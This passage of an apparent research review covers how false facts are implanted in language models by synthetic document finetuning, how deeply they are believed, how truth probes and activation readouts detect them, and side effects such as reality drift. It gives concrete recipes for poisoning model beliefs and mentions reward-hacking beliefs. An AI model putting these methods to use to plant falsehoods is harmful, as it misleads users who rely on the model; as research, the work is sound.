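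The results from the scripted argument support the second explanation, because it is hard to see why a belief would reverse every time the speaker changed. The weak effect of stories also fits this explanation, since the questions came after the story had ended, when the model was answering as an assistant again. But role-play does not always reverse a truth probe's output, as the earlier experiments with historical figures showed.

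A model can also update on evidence. If a reliable passage reports that Surat has a new mayor, the model should treat the old answer as out of date, and it would be odd to call this role-play. The correct explanation may therefore differ between prompts.

Researchers could separate the explanations by giving a model the same false claim either in a reliable-looking report or as the opinion of a character it has to play. They would then end the scene and ask for help with a practical task that depends on the fact. A model that was only playing a character should return to its original answer, while one that had accepted the report should keep using the new claim. Asking what an encyclopedia would say is a weaker test, because a model that had accepted the new claim could still report what encyclopedias usually say.

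Probes could provide more direct evidence. Researchers could train one probe for what is true in the world and another for what the current speaker would say, using examples where the two differ. If both probes gave correct readings during the same false statement, the model would be representing the real fact alongside the character's view. Researchers could then change each signal separately. Changing the speaker signal should affect what the model says in character, and changing the real-world signal should affect its answer to the practical task afterwards. A failure of the real-world probe would be weaker evidence that the model's belief had changed, because the information might still be present in a form the probe could not read.

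## False facts implanted by training

A passage in a prompt can change a model's answers, but training also changes its weights. Researchers can train a model on thousands of documents supporting a claim they made up, so they know that the claim is false and exactly which documents supported it. They can also compare the trained model with the original. They have none of this control with ordinary facts. Known falsehoods that the available sources support are nearly impossible to find outside experiments, and this method comes close to creating one.

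A language model learns only from text, so if the documents used to implant a false claim were its only evidence about that claim, a probe could find nothing in its activations that marks the claim as false. If an implanted falsehood still looks different from a fact, either the model's earlier training contradicts it or the implanting left its own trace in the activations. It is hard to tell which of these explains the difference.

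### From an invented fact to a trained model

The usual way to implant a false fact is synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model further on generated documents that assume a chosen claim is true. *Believe It or Not* used it to implant 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. For one fact, the researchers started with a description of a world in which professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, including background and consequences. A language model then listed types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, came up with ideas for each, wrote the documents and revised them. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and cost about $80 per fact.

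The researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and put the same tag in front of every synthetic document. The model received the tag as input but did not learn to write it. Without these precautions, the model tended to mention the implanted fact when answering loosely related questions.

| Type of false fact | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
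| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down an offer from LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | The tariffs that the US announced in April 2025 never took effect |

One entry in the last group, an attack on Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, really happened. According to a footnote, the false versions deny such events, so the list probably gives the true version by mistake. Either version would affect the model in much the same way, since its earlier training contained nothing about the event.

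For comparison, the researchers tried two other methods. The first was a system prompt asserting the fact. They had Claude write 20 persuasive versions and kept the most effective one. The second, AlphaEdit, overwrites individual associations in the weights, such as the one between cake baking and 350°F. It handles only one simple sentence at a time, so they split each description into many separate claims.

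### How deep the belief goes

Knowing that a claim is false doesn't tell researchers whether the model believes it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking an implanted belief takes essentially the same methods as checking any other belief. The forum post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs. Testing several of these tendencies therefore makes sense.

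*Believe It or Not* first tested generality. The researchers asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers excluded ambiguous answers. Prompting and document training both produced models that used the false facts in such tasks, except for many of the egregious ones, while AlphaEdit mostly failed to do so.

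Prompting did much worse on tests of robustness. The researchers told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the false claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim, whereas models trained on documents usually defended it unless it was egregious. Even a document-trained model's answer could depend on the question. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

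More reasoning made little difference. In Qwen3-32B, the implanted beliefs persisted through up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning, and the model switched answers in at most 10% of cases. This is weaker evidence that the beliefs were firmly held than it seems, because models that began with the true answer rarely switched either.

The trained models might only have been pretending to believe the false facts. To test this, the researchers told a model without this training to pretend that a false fact was true. It did well on direct questions but badly when also told to scrutinise its reasoning, unlike the models trained on documents. The researchers also trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend, and the belief disappeared when they removed the instruction. Simple role-play is therefore a poor explanation for the main results.

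An implanted belief can pass such tests and still influence a model less than researchers hoped. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) adapted the tests to beliefs about reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. It reports that models implanted with these beliefs still developed broader misbehaviour when trained on such exploits.

### Implanted facts and truth probes

To test whether the model also represented the false facts as true internally, the researchers trained a standard truth probe by logistic regression on the last token's activation at layer 35. The training data were 200 statements that assigned real things to categories, some correctly (an airline is a company) and some wrongly (an airline is a plant). The researchers then turned multiple-choice questions about each implanted fact into pairs of statements, one with the implanted answer and one with the correct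 answer. They counted a success when the probe labelled the implanted statement true and the correct one false.

Document training and prompting both reversed the probe's reading for most facts outside the egregious group. A standard probe can therefore give the same reading for a belief that survives a debate and one that does not. Adding the instruction to scrutinise partly distinguished the two methods, because the probe then returned to the correct answers more often in prompted models than in document-trained ones.

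The researchers used a second probe to test whether implanted false facts share any detectable feature. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a single Llama 3.1 8B model and included 20 other facts that they had not implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 facts, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each fact. The probe had to classify the implanted true facts as true, so it could not do well just by detecting recent training on synthetic text.

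This probe caught most of the false facts. It missed all the events after the model's cutoff and three of the five events before it. The researchers describe the facts it missed as linearly indistinguishable from genuine knowledge. That is slightly too strong, because the test shows only that a direction learned from the other topics doesn't separate these facts from true ones. But a direction fitted to a single topic could separate almost any two small groups of statements, so looking for a shared direction is more useful.

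### Prior plausibility and apparent credibility

The facts that the second probe missed were also among the most plausible before training. To measure plausibility, the researchers gave the original model two-option questions about each fact and recorded the probability it assigned to the false option. That probability predicted how well document training later worked, with an r² near 0.6 on most tests. Asking the model to rate each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 was less informative.

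A simple rule for updating on evidence gives a similar pattern:

odds after training = odds before training × strength of the evidence.

Suppose the documents multiply a claim's odds by 100. A claim that starts with a probability of 0.3 rises to about 0.98, while one that starts at 0.001 rises only to about 0.09. We don't know that training follows this rule, but it would explain why additional documents helped more with egregious facts. The r² also depends partly on the choice of facts. These range from ordinary news to the claim that 2 + 2 has different answers in different places, and a narrower range would probably give a weaker relationship.

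The apparent credibility of the documents mattered little. The models learned the false facts about equally well whether the researchers rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none at all. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened some results, but it also made the documents more generic. In another experiment, the researchers started with documents that were vague and inconsistent and sometimes contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Making these documents consistent and having them restate the claim directly helped a lot, while making them more realistic helped much less.

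The researchers began each document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened only the egregious beliefs, although the model could identify the documents as false when asked. So a model may be able to judge a document's reliability and still learn its content as fact.

Two differences may explain the apparent conflict between these results and the earlier experiment, in which models learned more from definitions under a reliable tag. Those models had first been trained on data where the tag predicted which definitions were right, while nothing in the finetuning here taught the model that a famous institution or a warning should affect how much it learned. All the documents in a run also supported the same claim, so the model never saw a credible source disagree with a doubtful one.

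### Implanting many facts at once

Training a new model for every fact is slow. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* instead trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of facts. Each document came after a special tag containing its fact, and the model learned to continue from the tag as if the fact were true. The researchers could then put a new false fact in the tag and use the model normally. They counted the fact as believed only if the model acted on it without mentioning the tag or the prompt, even in its written reasoning.

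On simple questions about new facts, this belief rate was 0.09 in the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Part of the increase comes from the definition, which excludes answers that cite the prompt. The original model often accepted a fact in the tag but said where it had found it. The problem is clearest in the larger Qwen3.6-27B. It acted on up to about 90% of new facts, but its rate without citing the prompt never exceeded 0.2. Under repeated objections, the Qwen3-8B version gave up its beliefs more readily than models trained on a single fact.

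The earlier figures for different numbers of documents per fact come from the same study and also refer to new facts in the tag. In the study's table, 8% is the result for the untrained model and 21% is the result for one document per fact. The figures therefore show how well the habit of trusting the tag generalises, not how repetition strengthens a particular claim.

### Reading falsity layer by layer

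A model can learn to stop mentioning the tag without believing what is in it, so the researchers also looked for signs of doubt in its activations. The final step of a language model converts the last layer's activation into a score for every token. Applying the same step to an earlier layer gives a rough idea of the words its activation points towards, but earlier layers can encode information differently. The Jacobian lens corrects for this with a matrix J that estimates how a change in the earlier activation h would change the final one:

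token scores = final step applied to Jh.

At each layer, the researchers counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens were on a list of words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", in English and Chinese. The count can therefore range from 0 to 10. They averaged it over layers 16 to 28 of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers. Taken just after the model had read the fact in the tag, the results were:

| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
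|---|---|---|
| Original | true | 0.007 |
| Original | false | 0.534 |
| Trained on one false fact | that fact | 0.006 |
| Trained on one false fact | another model's false fact | 0.324 |
| Trained on many facts with the tag | new false fact | 0.013 |
| Trained on many facts with the tag | new true fact | 0.010 |

In the models trained on one fact, the count for that fact fell by 0.528 compared with the original model. But the count for other false facts also fell by 0.210, so about 40% of the drop was not specific to the implanted belief.

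The tag-trained models showed a similar general effect. When the researchers put simple false statements in the system prompt without a tag, the original model's count was 1.74, while the trained models' counts were between 0.31 and 0.34. Inside the tag, the trained models' counts were almost zero. Refitting the lens for each trained model gave the same results, so an outdated lens doesn't explain the drop. The models may have learned to accept the facts in the tag, or they may have learned that text in this position needs no checking.

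The readout failed to predict which facts the tag-trained model would abandon under pressure. The correlation between a fact's falsity count and how often the model held on to the fact through two rebuttals was only 0.03. After further training that rewarded the model for using facts without mentioning the tag, the correlation was −0.37. A low count is therefore some evidence that a model accepts a fact, but a poor measure of how firmly it does so.

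### Real, fictional and made-up things

If training makes a model less likely to flag falsehoods in general, it may also change what the model treats as real. To check this, the same study asked questions such as "Is Hogwarts real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of the two possible next words:

p = P(real) / [P(real) + P(fictional)].

The difference between the average p for real things and the average p for invented ones is 1 if the model separates them perfectly. For invented names such as the Ondari River, which had nothing to do with the training documents, the results were:

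| Model | Average p, real | Average p, invented | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Trained on one false fact | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Trained on many facts with the tag | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

The models became more likely to accept invented things, even after training on a single false fact, but no less likely to accept real ones. Famous fiction was much less affected, with separation falling from 0.992 to 0.925 after training on one fact. The comparison may favour the tag method, though, because its training data included ordinary questions answered by the original model, and the single-fact training apparently had no such safeguard.

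Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, call this effect reality drift and show that it depends on when a model reads the documents. Researchers usually train a finished assistant. Nutter and colleagues instead trained the base version, measured the change in its weights, and added that change to the assistant:

new assistant = old assistant + (base after documents − base before documents).

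They tested real things such as penicillin, fictional ones such as the Millennium Falcon, and made-up ones such as a drug called tavoxidine. The documents described AI models with particular habits, such as promoting animal welfare. The table gives the separation in percentage points, averaged over four habits:

| Model | Qwen3-14B, real vs made-up | Qwen3-14B, real vs fictional | Llama-3.3-70B, real vs made-up | Llama-3.3-70B, real vs fictional |
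|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 87.4 | 84.8 | 78.0 | 86.5 |
| Assistant trained on the documents | 31.4 | 38.6 | 22.6 | 50.3 |
| Change transferred from the base version | 69.7 | 63.0 | 66.1 | 81.2 |

After direct training, Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, compared with 25% after the transfer and 1% originally. The transfer sometimes produced weaker versions of the intended habits, which could explain some of the smaller drift. But when Nutter and colleagues implanted five false facts and compared models that believed them about equally, the separation from made-up things was still 80.5 points after the transfer and 60.3 after direct training.

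Putting a tag in front of the documents also helped. In assistants trained directly, it lowered the average probability they gave to made-up things being real from 58.8% to 27.7%. Models trained with the tagged recipe of *Believe It or Not* may therefore drift less than the table suggests.

Nutter and colleagues also tested the same models with truth probes, which they trained on unrelated facts and applied to statements that something exists. In Qwen3-14B, the gap between real and made-up things shrank from 30.0 to 9.7 points after direct training, mainly because the scores of real things fell from 76% to 60%. The scores of made-up things rose only from 45% to 50%. Both the model's answers and the probe scores show a weaker distinction, but they differ on whether the change came mainly from real or made-up things. A probe score for a single implanted claim is therefore hard to interpret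 without scores for unrelated real and made-up things in the same model.

### Traces of finetuning

Training on a narrow topic also leaves marks that have nothing to do with particular claims. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models from before and after such training on the same 10,000 passages of unrelated text. For each of the first five tokens, they computed

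trace = average of (activation after training − activation before training)

at the middle layer. They then translated the trace into words and steered the trained model with it. For a model trained on the false baking facts, the words included "culinary", and the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about baking cakes.

Minder and colleagues gave these results to a GPT-5 agent, which could also ask the models five questions. The agent identified the general purpose of the training in 91% of 33 models, compared with 39% for an agent that had only ordinary conversations and up to 50 questions.

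The traces probably come from overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict the documents better by always favouring cake-related text. Replacing the part of the activations along the trace with values from the original model made the trained models worse at predicting the finetuning documents, but made two of the three models tested better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing in as much web text as synthetic text removed most of the trace, though in Llama 3.2 1B it also weakened the implanted beliefs.

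### Is the trace a mark of falsity?

The trace that training on a false fact leaves in a model is not, by itself, evidence that the model recognises the fact as false. The trace appears even on unrelated text, and it reveals the topic of the implanted claim but not whether the claim is true. Minder and colleagues also found this kind of trace in models trained to play a word-guessing game, which involved no false fact. *Believe It or Not* gives more direct evidence. The researchers asked trained models which false information they had recently learned, and separately which true information. The models mentioned the implanted fact about equally often in both cases. The fact was unusually prominent, but the models did not seem to recognise it as false.

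A model that knew researchers implant falsehoods by training on synthetic documents could still treat the trace of such training as a reason for suspicion. *Believe It or Not* tested this by training a model on an article about the method before implanting the facts, or by placing the article in the prompt afterwards. Neither reduced the model's belief in them.

The probe that caught most of the implanted falsehoods is more likely to detect falsity itself, because it was also trained to classify implanted true facts as true. When the researchers left those facts out of its training, it caught more of the false claims about events before the cutoff, presumably because it could then also use traces of the synthetic documents. Even with those facts included, the probe may partly detect something other than falsity. A sparse autoencoder linked its direction to features for conspiracy theories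 and false geography, but also for hypothetical scenarios and for things being normal or conventional. The synthetic documents contained many more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, so the probe may have learned to associate surprise with falsehood.

The probe may also detect conflict with earlier training. That would explain why it missed every event after the cutoff, since the model had learned nothing that those claims could contradict. Researchers could test this by finding true facts that the original model confidently rejects and implanting them with the same kind of documents, matched for how often the text expresses surprise. If a probe flagged these corrections as false, it would be detecting disagreement with what the model had learned before. If it classified them as true but still flagged equally unexpected falsehoods, the difference would have to come from something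 else, such as how well each claim fits the rest of the model's knowledge.
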